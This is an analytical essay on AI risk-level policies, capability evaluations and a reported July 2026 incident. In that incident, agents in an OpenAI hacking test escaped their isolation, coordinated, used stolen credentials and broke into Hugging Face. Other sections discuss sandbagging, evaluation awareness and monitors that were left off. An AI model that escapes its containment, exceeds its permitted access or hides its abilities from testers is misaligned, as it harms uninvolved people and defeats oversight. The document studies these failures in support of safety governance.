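Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still followed the biological pattern fairly closely. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) had two sets of safeguards, one against misuse and one against theft of the model's weights. In mid-May 2025 all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, which meant they were trained to refuse harmful requests and secured against most opportunistic thieves. A model able to give novices significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from non-state thieves.

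If the testers couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having passed it. Biologists apply the same logic when they keep a relative of a level 4 virus at level 4. Suppose the harm from leaving a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards is 50 times the burden of adding them. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, the company should upgrade whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/50, or 2 percent. If they would prevent only half of it, the chance must exceed 4 percent. Anthropic followed this default within days of the policy taking effect, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model needed those safeguards.

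Anthropic had not finished defining the higher levels. It expected that a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state would need ASL-4, but it had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve. It promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with the third version of its policy, which it had revised four times by July. The new version keeps capability thresholds but has no fixed package of safeguards for each. Instead, the developer should make a strong argument that the danger is under control. Anthropic says this is because nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. In the same version, the company also dropped its promise to hold back even if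 its rivals did not.

For novel weapons, the developer would have to argue that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. For sabotage by the model itself, the first argument could be as simple as showing that the model isn't capable enough to do it. Later arguments would need evidence about how closely people monitor the model and whether it tends to deceive them. At the highest threshold, the developer would also have to consider that an AI system may have tampered with the evidence.

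Some fixed levels remain. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with known weapons. For novel weapons and automated research, it suggests security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five security levels that the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024. RAND designed SL4 to stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Fixed levels probably survive in security because much the same measures protect a model's weights from theft whatever the model can do. Measures against misuse have to be more specific, since a filter that catches questions about nerve gas won't stop a request for help breaking into a power station.

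The stated reason is credible, because Anthropic had left ASL-4 blank for more than two years. The WHO had made a similar move for laboratories, although it knew far more about the hazards. But a fixed level is easier for outsiders to check. A reader could compare the ASL-3 requirements with what the company had done and see whether it had met them, while the strength of an argument is a matter of judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it says that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

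Fixed levels did not fully restrain companies either. In the May 2025 revision, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights, and it brought the level into force about a week later. But the requirement was published, so outsiders could see that it had changed, and some objected. Under the new approach, a company can accept a weaker argument without changing any published requirement.

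In my view of the evidence the trade is worse at the bottom of the ladder than at the top.

 

The safeguards against known weapons were already specific, and a fixed requirement for them removes little flexibility. At higher risk levels, Anthropic had specified hardly any safeguards, so it had little to give up, but its old promise did put pressure on it to specify them before it trained a more dangerous model. Anthropic hopes to recreate that pressure by publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

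### What doubling the pace of research means

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a risk in measurable terms. The risk is that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives before people can prepare for it. In 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic also used an earlier warning point, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

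The 2026 policy has a single, higher threshold. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress in AI reaches double its normal rate and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

Doubling the rate here means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and methods that are three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scale-up", equivalent to using nine times the computation with the old methods. A second normal year multiplies that by nine again, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold scale-up in one year, not 18-fold.

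Automated researchers might find better methods quickly, but new chips and power stations take longer to build. If computation still grew only 3-fold in the year, methods would have to improve 27-fold to reach the total of 81, which is three normal years of progress (3 × 3 × 3). Under these assumptions, AI would have to triple the pace of progress in methods to double the overall pace. Doubling researchers' productivity might therefore not be enough. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling the overall pace, but does not work through the figures.

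The difference is harder to see over short periods. After three months, normal progress in this example would produce a scale-up of about 1.7 times, and doubled progress a scale-up of 3 times. One unusually good idea or a large batch of new chips could produce a similar gap. Anthropic therefore compares the current pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It also counts an expected doubling, so it doesn't have to wait a full year for proof. Even so, Anthropic may confirm that a threshold based on the pace of progress has been crossed only after the acceleration has begun, and it concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

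### A public hazard scale

The US proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would have several federal bodies, rather than companies, set common hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. These bodies include the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. Their scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, along with an implementation plan. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check whether the safeguards matched the level.

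The proposal is modeled on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. The department sorts facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, with a threshold quantity for each substance. If a site holds several substances, staff divide the amount of each by its threshold and add the results. A site with 60 percent of the threshold quantity of one substance and 50 percent of another has a total of 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1.

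AI has no comparable sum. Nobody can say that a model is 60 percent of the way to designing a pathogen and 50 percent of the way to evading the checks on people who order DNA, let alone add the two figures. Training computation is the closest equivalent to an inventory, but it is only good enough for an initial sorting of models by risk.

Another feature of the nuclear system transfers better to AI. When officials categorise a facility, they consider what could escape if the safeguards failed. An AI regulator could likewise classify a model by what it can do with its refusals and filters removed. A company then couldn't get a lower risk level by pointing to a filter that someone might later bypass, and the regulator would assess the filter's strength separately.

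The case for a public scale is strongest where the companies' thresholds differ. With one set of definitions, an examiner could compare two models directly, and a court could judge whether a developer had taken the precautions expected at its model's risk level. The companies also could no longer change a threshold as their own models approached it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* bases its other measures on the scale, arguing that examiners can't enforce requirements that nobody has set.

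Writing the scale would be harder than the comparison with germs and plutonium suggests. Real incidents can help the agencies set the lower levels, but the disasters that the highest levels are meant to prevent haven't happened, so the agencies have nothing to test those levels against. They would also face the difficulty that led Anthropic to abandon its own levels. Government laboratories know more than AI companies about pathogens and nuclear weapons, which should help with those thresholds, but they have no similar advantage on loss of control. The proposal also sets a deadline for publishing the scale but none for revising it, even though Anthropic changed its own policy five times between February and July 2026.

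A workable scale might therefore have specific rules at its lower levels and leave more open at the higher ones. The agencies could specify safeguards for dangers they understand, such as help with known weapons, and require a reviewed argument for the rest until they know enough to write a rule. They would have to say in advance who judges the argument. Otherwise, the top of the public scale would give companies as much discretion as Anthropic's policy does.

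### Which conditions levels depend on

Of the five conditions for staging, fixed levels depend most on the next stage resembling the last. People can write the safeguards for a level in advance only if they have a fair idea of what will need them. Biologists could do this for viruses they had never seen, because a new virus still travels in air, fluids or living hosts. AI developers can expect the next model to run on computers and to have weights that someone might steal, which is why security levels apply comparatively well to new models. They know much less about what the next model will be able to do, or what uses people will find for it.

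Risk levels also work only if harm, or at least the ability to cause it, shows early. Anthropic's old default of treating a model as dangerous when testers were unsure about it protects only against doubts the testers know they have. If a model hides an ability so well that the tests don't detect it, nobody has a reason to move the model to a higher level.

Companies will assign some models the wrong risk level, so they need to be able to correct the mistake. A laboratory that discovers its virus is more dangerous than expected can move the work to a more secure building. Similarly, a company can restrict access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published. A model whose level is in doubt should therefore stay on the company's servers, even if its most likely level would permit publication. Assigning a risk level doesn't by itself limit the harm a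 model can do before the company corrects a mistake.

Risk levels also have to apply to every developer whose model could do the same harm. A national hazard scale would give American companies a common rule, but a dangerous model trained elsewhere could still reach American users, especially if its developer published the weights. Biosafety has a similar problem because countries enforce their laboratory rules unevenly and germs cross borders. AI developers, however, distribute their models on purpose, so a dangerous model can spread without first escaping from a laboratory, as a germ must.

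## Testing which level a model has reached

Before a developer can assign a risk level to a new model, it has to run capability evaluations, which test whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Thresholds usually describe things that testers can't safely try, such as helping a stranger make a weapon, so testers have to measure something similar and infer from the results whether the model could do the dangerous task.

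### From threat scenario to verdict

Suppose Juniper's developer wants to know whether the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make weapons. Its testers first write a threat scenario that describes who the attacker is, what the attacker wants to make and where such attempts usually fail. If most would-be attackers fail because they lack laboratory practice, a high score on textbook questions is weak evidence that Juniper would help them.

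The testers then pick harmless proxy tasks that require much the same skills as the scenario. Written questions cost little, and a program can mark the answers the same day. Trials with volunteers in a real laboratory come closer to the scenario but take months. A threshold about experts needs harder proxies than one about novices. Anthropic ran separate automated tests for its two biological thresholds on Claude Opus 4.8.

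In the next step, elicitation, the testers use a version of Juniper that doesn't refuse requests, connect it to search and other software, and let it try repeatedly. They may also train it on similar tasks to see whether a little training brings out an ability.

A raw score is hard to interpret without a comparison. For misuse, the natural comparison is uplift, or how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds on 5 percent of its attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^50). How dangerous that is depends on whether an attacker could tell a good answer from the bad ones, which may take seconds for a piece of software but weeks for a laboratory method.

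The company should also set its safety margin, the distance between the warning level and the threshold, before it sees any scores. The margin has to cover both what the testers may have missed and how much Juniper may improve before the next test. The company then has to judge whether Juniper is clearly below the warning level. Different tests often give conflicting evidence, so two careful committees could disagree about the same results.

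### Why failure proves less than success

If Juniper completes a task without cheating, it can do that task. The testers learn much less if it fails, because the model may lack the ability or their methods may have failed to bring it out.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, gave the example of a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory fault. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71 percent of the faults on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

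A clean result is still evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and better elicitation makes that evidence stronger. Suppose the testers start with a 30 percent estimate that Juniper has the ability. If their tests would reveal it 80 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 8 percent (0.3 × 0.2, divided by 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7). If the tests would reveal it only 40 percent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 20 percent. Nobody knows the true detection rate for a frontier model. Researchers can estimate it by testing models in which they have hidden an ability, but a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

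### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most biological evaluations take place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory, in the largest published trial of its kind at the time. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

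The participants worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced was harmless. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

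The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

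The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures pointed towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they added after the fact, and estimated that AI raised success at a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13 percent chance that the models at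 least doubled success.

One of those models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The trial doesn't show that this decision was wrong. A 13 percent chance is well above the 2 percent that justifies an upgrade when missing a danger would be 50 times as bad as applying the safeguards. But doubling a novice's success at one laboratory task is far less than supplying a weapon.

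On computer-based tasks, the benefit to novices was much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. In one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78, though a virology test with long written answers showed no clear difference. Laboratory work also needs skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups in the Boston trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

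The trial by Hong and colleagues does not show that computer tests always overstate the danger by a fixed amount. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and later users may be more skilled. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also soon became dated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the testing document released with the model in September, already treats that model as having reached the lower biological threshold. A human trial is the most realistic evidence available about uplift, but the models it tests may be several generations old by the time the results appear.

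### What evaluations cannot establish

Barnett and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that evaluations shouldn't be the main way to ensure safety. They held that a test's value depends on whether the model already exists and where the danger comes from.

| | People misuse the model | The model acts harmfully on its own |
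|---|---|---|
| Existing model | Testers can assess the risk in principle, if they draw out more than attackers would | No robust assessment, because the model may use abilities that testers never drew out |
| Future model | No reliable forecast, though tests after training may still find the ability before release | No reliable forecast, and tests after training may come too late |

To assess the risk of misuse, testers have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They have an advantage at first because they can use versions without safety training and retrain the model for the task. That advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights or the company publishes them, so a reassuring result for a model on the company's servers doesn't apply to a published one. Barnett and Thiergart thought this standard was achievable in principle but said evaluations in 2024 very probably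 fell short of it.

Testers of a model that acts on its own are in effect competing with it. They would need to draw out everything it could do for its own purposes, including things no person had thought of. They would also need to know how it tends to use its abilities, which Barnett and Thiergart said nobody could measure even in theory.

Forecasts usually rely on precursors, easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. They can fail if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is smaller than expected, so that a model develops both between one test and the next. The two abilities may also appear at once, perhaps because a single improvement in training produced them, and then even frequent tests give no warning.

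The argument is more convincing for models that act on their own than for misuse. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5 to 71 percent shows how badly a weak test can underestimate a model's ability, and that better testers can close much of the gap. But nobody could have known from the first result how large the gap was.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. By January 2026, METR (2026) had reported that its updated collection had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR described the resulting uncertainty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A test that a model nearly always passes establishes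 a minimum for its ability, but can't distinguish a model slightly above that minimum from one far above it.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also warned that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, partly because the testing takes so much skilled work. If two specialists attempt each of 50 new tasks, and each attempt takes a working week, the work adds up to 4,000 hours, or about two years for one person.

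Open-ended work raises a different problem because no program can mark it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, described a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these are among the best evidence that models can't yet replace researchers, but they depend on people's opinions and are slow to collect.

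The trend in time horizons has held up better than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Uncertainty in the horizons is a problem for stage gates because their thresholds concern the level a model has reached.

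Equal ratios between time horizons don't represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were of nearly equal difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A safety margin of "a tenth of the threshold" could give plenty of warning in one range and very little in another.

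These findings support Barnett and Thiergart on upper limits and add a practical reason, which is that even skilled testers can run out of tasks that are hard enough. The evidence on forecasting is mixed. A steady doubling time allows reasonable predictions of average ability, which is more than their paper might lead a reader to expect. But in January Cotra's median forecast was a longest horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, and by early March she considered her forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, so it can't show whether her January forecast was right. None of this predicts when a particular dangerous ability will arrive, which was Barnett and Thiergart's main concern.

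### Models that recognise a test

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues also found that models exploit loopholes in tests more often, and warned that both trends could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026), reported more signs of evaluation awareness in the model.

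A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. If Juniper recognises a test of ability, its score is still valid unless it holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. But a model that behaves well when it recognises a test of behaviour may behave differently in real use. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argued that staged temptations can expose bad behaviour but can't prove that a model is trustworthy.

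Testers can look for signs of sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this review helped establish that the model was probably not sandbagging, and that it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. METR added that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

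Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges two relevant limitations of its assessment of whether models might act against the company. Evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. If both happened together, testers could miss a large change.

### The biological verdict on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic released its most capable public model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic judged that the underlying model, which both share, remained below the higher biological threshold, which covers novel weapons.

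Part of the evidence came from exercises in which people used the model on stand-in problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 two months earlier. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

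The conclusion depends on which of these measures counts most. A threshold based on time saved would look close, since the estimate nearly doubled between the two models. But Anthropic gave more weight to the failures of judgment because its threshold concerns replacing experts. It had reasoned the same way about Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

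Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what higher score would have reversed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump before it happened, because someone might find a way around the model's characteristic failures. This is probably the weakest part of the case. If a verdict rests on a few persistent weaknesses, a single advance in training could remove them, or a user who is good at judging ideas but lacks other skills could make up for them.

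Anthropic has also changed the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, the wording used to be about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It is now about replacing world-leading specialists, which Anthropic called a clarification. Participants' statements that they couldn't have finished in time without the model would probably have counted for more under the earlier wording. Publishing a numerical threshold before the test would answer Mowshowitz's question and make such changes easier to judge.

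Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 acknowledged "some uncertainty" about the same judgment. Anthropic released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5, and later applied them to Opus 5.5. Using stronger safeguards than the judgment requires reduces the damage if the judgment is wrong.

### Wider margins, repeated tests and outside testers

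The simplest way to handle uncertain tests is to widen the safety margin, and Barnett and Thiergart recommended much more conservative limits for this reason. Suppose a company decides that a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, calls for stronger safeguards. If it tests every three months and horizons double every 3.6 months, a model's horizon may grow 1.8-fold before the next test. With a further factor of 2 for better scaffolding and 2.3 for measurement error, the combined margin is about 8. The company should then act at about 20 hours, which the best public models have already passed.

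A margin that covers every known error may therefore require the strongest safeguards all the time, which makes the model less useful to ordinary users. Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. Blocking harmless requests is easier to justify in biology, where fewer users need the blocked information, than in software security, where defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

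The company also has to decide what to do when an estimate falls very close to a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it found no sustained doubling caused by AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly as much as 3-fold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. Under Anthropic's old rule for doubtful cases, an estimate of 1.9 would have triggered the safeguards.

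More frequent tests reduce the margin a company needs. In the example, monthly tests would raise the warning level from about 20 hours to about 29. Tests during training also help with dangers that could arise before release, such as theft or harmful behaviour inside the company. But if each test has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, five independent tests have a 41 percent chance of producing at least one. Repeating tests adds little when they all miss the same thing, and it can't give warning of an ability that appears together with its precursor.

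Outside testers can find blind spots that the developer's own staff share. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested that model before release. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks to study the model's effect on AI research. It did not aim to check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold, and its work did not cover biology.

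Barnett and Thiergart asked for considerably more access for outside testers, who would get everything the developer's own testers have, including versions without safety training, the ability to retrain the model and the best scaffolding. They suggested that the outsiders test first, that the developer then run its own evaluations, and that the outsiders finally review those results and follow up on anything doubtful. Ten business days would leave little time for the last step, while an attacker could keep trying for as long as the model remained available.

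## Running experiments on models that may be dangerous

Testing how well a model can hack is dangerous when testers remove its safeguards, because an unrestrained model is then running on the company's own computers. Training is dangerous for a similar reason, because the model takes a huge number of actions before developers have finished teaching it which ones to avoid. Both are experiments with uncertain results, and a failure can hurt people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, for example, a hacking test at OpenAI ended in a break-in at another company.

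### Sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment

Medical researchers have had written rules for dangerous experiments since the 1940s. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) adapted them to new technology. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to judge its risks and benefits. A bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental. Nuclear power mostly isn't either, after fifty years of use, but storing its waste for up to 10,000 years still is.

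The idea of society as a laboratory goes back at least to Chicago sociologists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who treated the city as a place where experiments were already under way. One of them, Albion Small, remarked that social scientists mostly have their experiments arranged for them. The philosopher Karl Popper later argued for reforming society in small steps, each tried in a limited area so that people could learn from mistakes. Van de Poel concluded that introducing a new technology is an experiment whether or not anybody plans it as one, and that it is better to plan it.

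For the ethics, he went through three codes of medical research. They were the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US government's Common Rule. He sorted their articles under four principles from medical ethics and then rewrote them as 16 conditions for technology:

- **Avoiding harm (1–7).** Experimenters use other reasonable ways of learning first. They monitor the experiment, remain able and willing to stop it, contain its risks and scale it up deliberately. They also keep the set-up flexible and avoid weakening society's ability to cope with surprises.
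- **Doing good (8–9).** They can reasonably expect a benefit to society, and everyone knows who is responsible for what.
- **Respecting autonomy (10–13).** The people exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. A body with democratic legitimacy has approved it.
- **Justice (14–16).** Vulnerable people get extra protection or particular benefits, risks and benefits fall fairly, and any harm is reversible or leads to compensation.

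Individual informed consent, which is central to medical research, isn't on the list. Van de Poel argued that it works badly for technology because a nuclear accident, for example, affects all the neighbours. Asking each of them for consent would give each a veto, and the developer often can't identify everyone at risk or tell them what the risks are. He replaced individual consent with collective approval, and added the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it so that a majority can't simply sacrifice a minority.

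*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, for instance, has since applied the framework to AI systems that employers introduce at work. The framework's main weakness is vagueness. For example, it requires experimenters to contain risks "as far as reasonably possible", which two companies could interpret very differently.

### The record of high-containment laboratories

Microbiologists have tried to contain dangerous experiments for much longer than AI developers have. Surveys cited in the American biosafety manual found 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978, and a search covering the following two decades found 1,267 infections and 22 deaths. Blacksell and colleagues, in a 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe*, counted 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 pathogen escapes from laboratories between 2000 and 2021. The totals suggest improvement, but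 they include only published cases.

Calculating a rate also requires a count of how much work the laboratories did. In a 2014 article calling for a moratorium on some virus research, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used American records for level 3 laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated germs. The records showed four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. At that rate, a single laboratory would average one infection every 500 years, and a hundred laboratories together would average one every five years.

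Most of these infections do not spread beyond the person who caught them. Those that do spread tend to have mundane causes. In 2004, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, apparently because colleagues had treated the virus to kill it and then taken it out of high containment without properly checking that the treatment had worked. Nine people fell ill, most of whom had never worked at the institute, and one researcher's mother died.

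Three years later, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright in England, where two organisations worked with the virus on the same site. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains and that vehicles had carried contaminated soil off the site. The virus reached eight farms. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work but hadn't settled who should pay.

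Neither accident required an unusually dangerous experiment. In Beijing, researchers trusted a safeguard they hadn't verified, and at Pirbright nobody took responsibility for a known fault. Laboratory workers also often fail to notice an exposure when it happens. In the older American surveys, fewer than a fifth of infections followed a known accident.

### How a hacking test reached Hugging Face

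In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's own account, explains that the company used these tests to decide which safeguards the models would need on release. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some may have had no solution. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol.

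OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests for attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says this was "to allow full testing of cyber risks". OpenAI had also left out protections used in its public products, including standing instructions to the model, automatic review of risky actions and filters that detect misuse.

OpenAI had a good reason to reduce refusals, since a model that refuses every task scores zero however capable it is. Some of the other protections might also have lowered the scores. But OpenAI could have had a monitor watch the models and alert staff without affecting the scores.

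OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but not on these tests. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated the model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This was a mistake in the experiment's design. The test was meant to find out how capable the model was, so the precautions should not have depended on a guess about the answer.

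The agents, copies of the models that each worked on a task, were supposed to be offline and separate from one another. They got past both restrictions, exchanged messages, and searched other companies' systems for solutions. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved. Some agents refused to join in, and those that joined did not score higher as a result. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune that the models had never strayed from their assignment and had just found an aggressive way to complete it.

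OpenAI missed several chances to step in. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and security staff repaired it and allowed testing to resume. The people leading that response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

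According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut the models out two days later and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found out days after the attack, but accounts differ on how. OpenAI says that one of its own security alerts on 19 July led it to the cause, and that it then told Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's Office's lawsuit against the company, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims to have found the cause only after hearing about the attack from Hugging Face.

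None of the people exposed had agreed to take part in a test. They included Hugging Face's staff and users, and the agents found and used login credentials for some of these people's accounts. They also included a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, because the agents took over that customer's application.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data to a public page. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the AI tools it hosts, TechCentral.ie reported, and OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected its customers' data.

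Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is speculative, but the minimal damage in July is poor evidence that the test was safe. The agents were looking for answers to a test and had little use for most of what they could reach. Once they were out, the damage depended more on what they were looking for than on any limit OpenAI had set, so the first condition for staging, that early harm stays bounded, was met mostly by luck.

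### The incident against the sixteen conditions

It is fair to judge the July test by Van de Poel's conditions because the test exposed outsiders to an experimental technology. He wrote the conditions for technologies entering society, so they wouldn't ordinarily apply to a contained test, which isn't supposed to reach society. His first condition even encourages laboratory tests as a way to learn before release.

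| Condition | The July test | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn | A contained test was a sensible way to measure hacking ability before release | Met |
| 2. Monitoring | The reasoning monitors were off for these tests | Not met |
| 3. Able and willing to stop | OpenAI could stop the runs, but resumed them in July without understanding the warning signs | Partly met |
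| 4. Containment of risks | OpenAI had tested the isolation but had few safeguards behind it | Not met |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, according to California, and some used enormous amounts of reasoning | Not met |
| 6. Flexible set-up | OpenAI could change or abandon the test | Met |
| 7. No weakening of resilience | Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems, though both companies recovered | Partly met |
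| 8. Expected benefit to society | The results would help OpenAI choose safeguards | Met |
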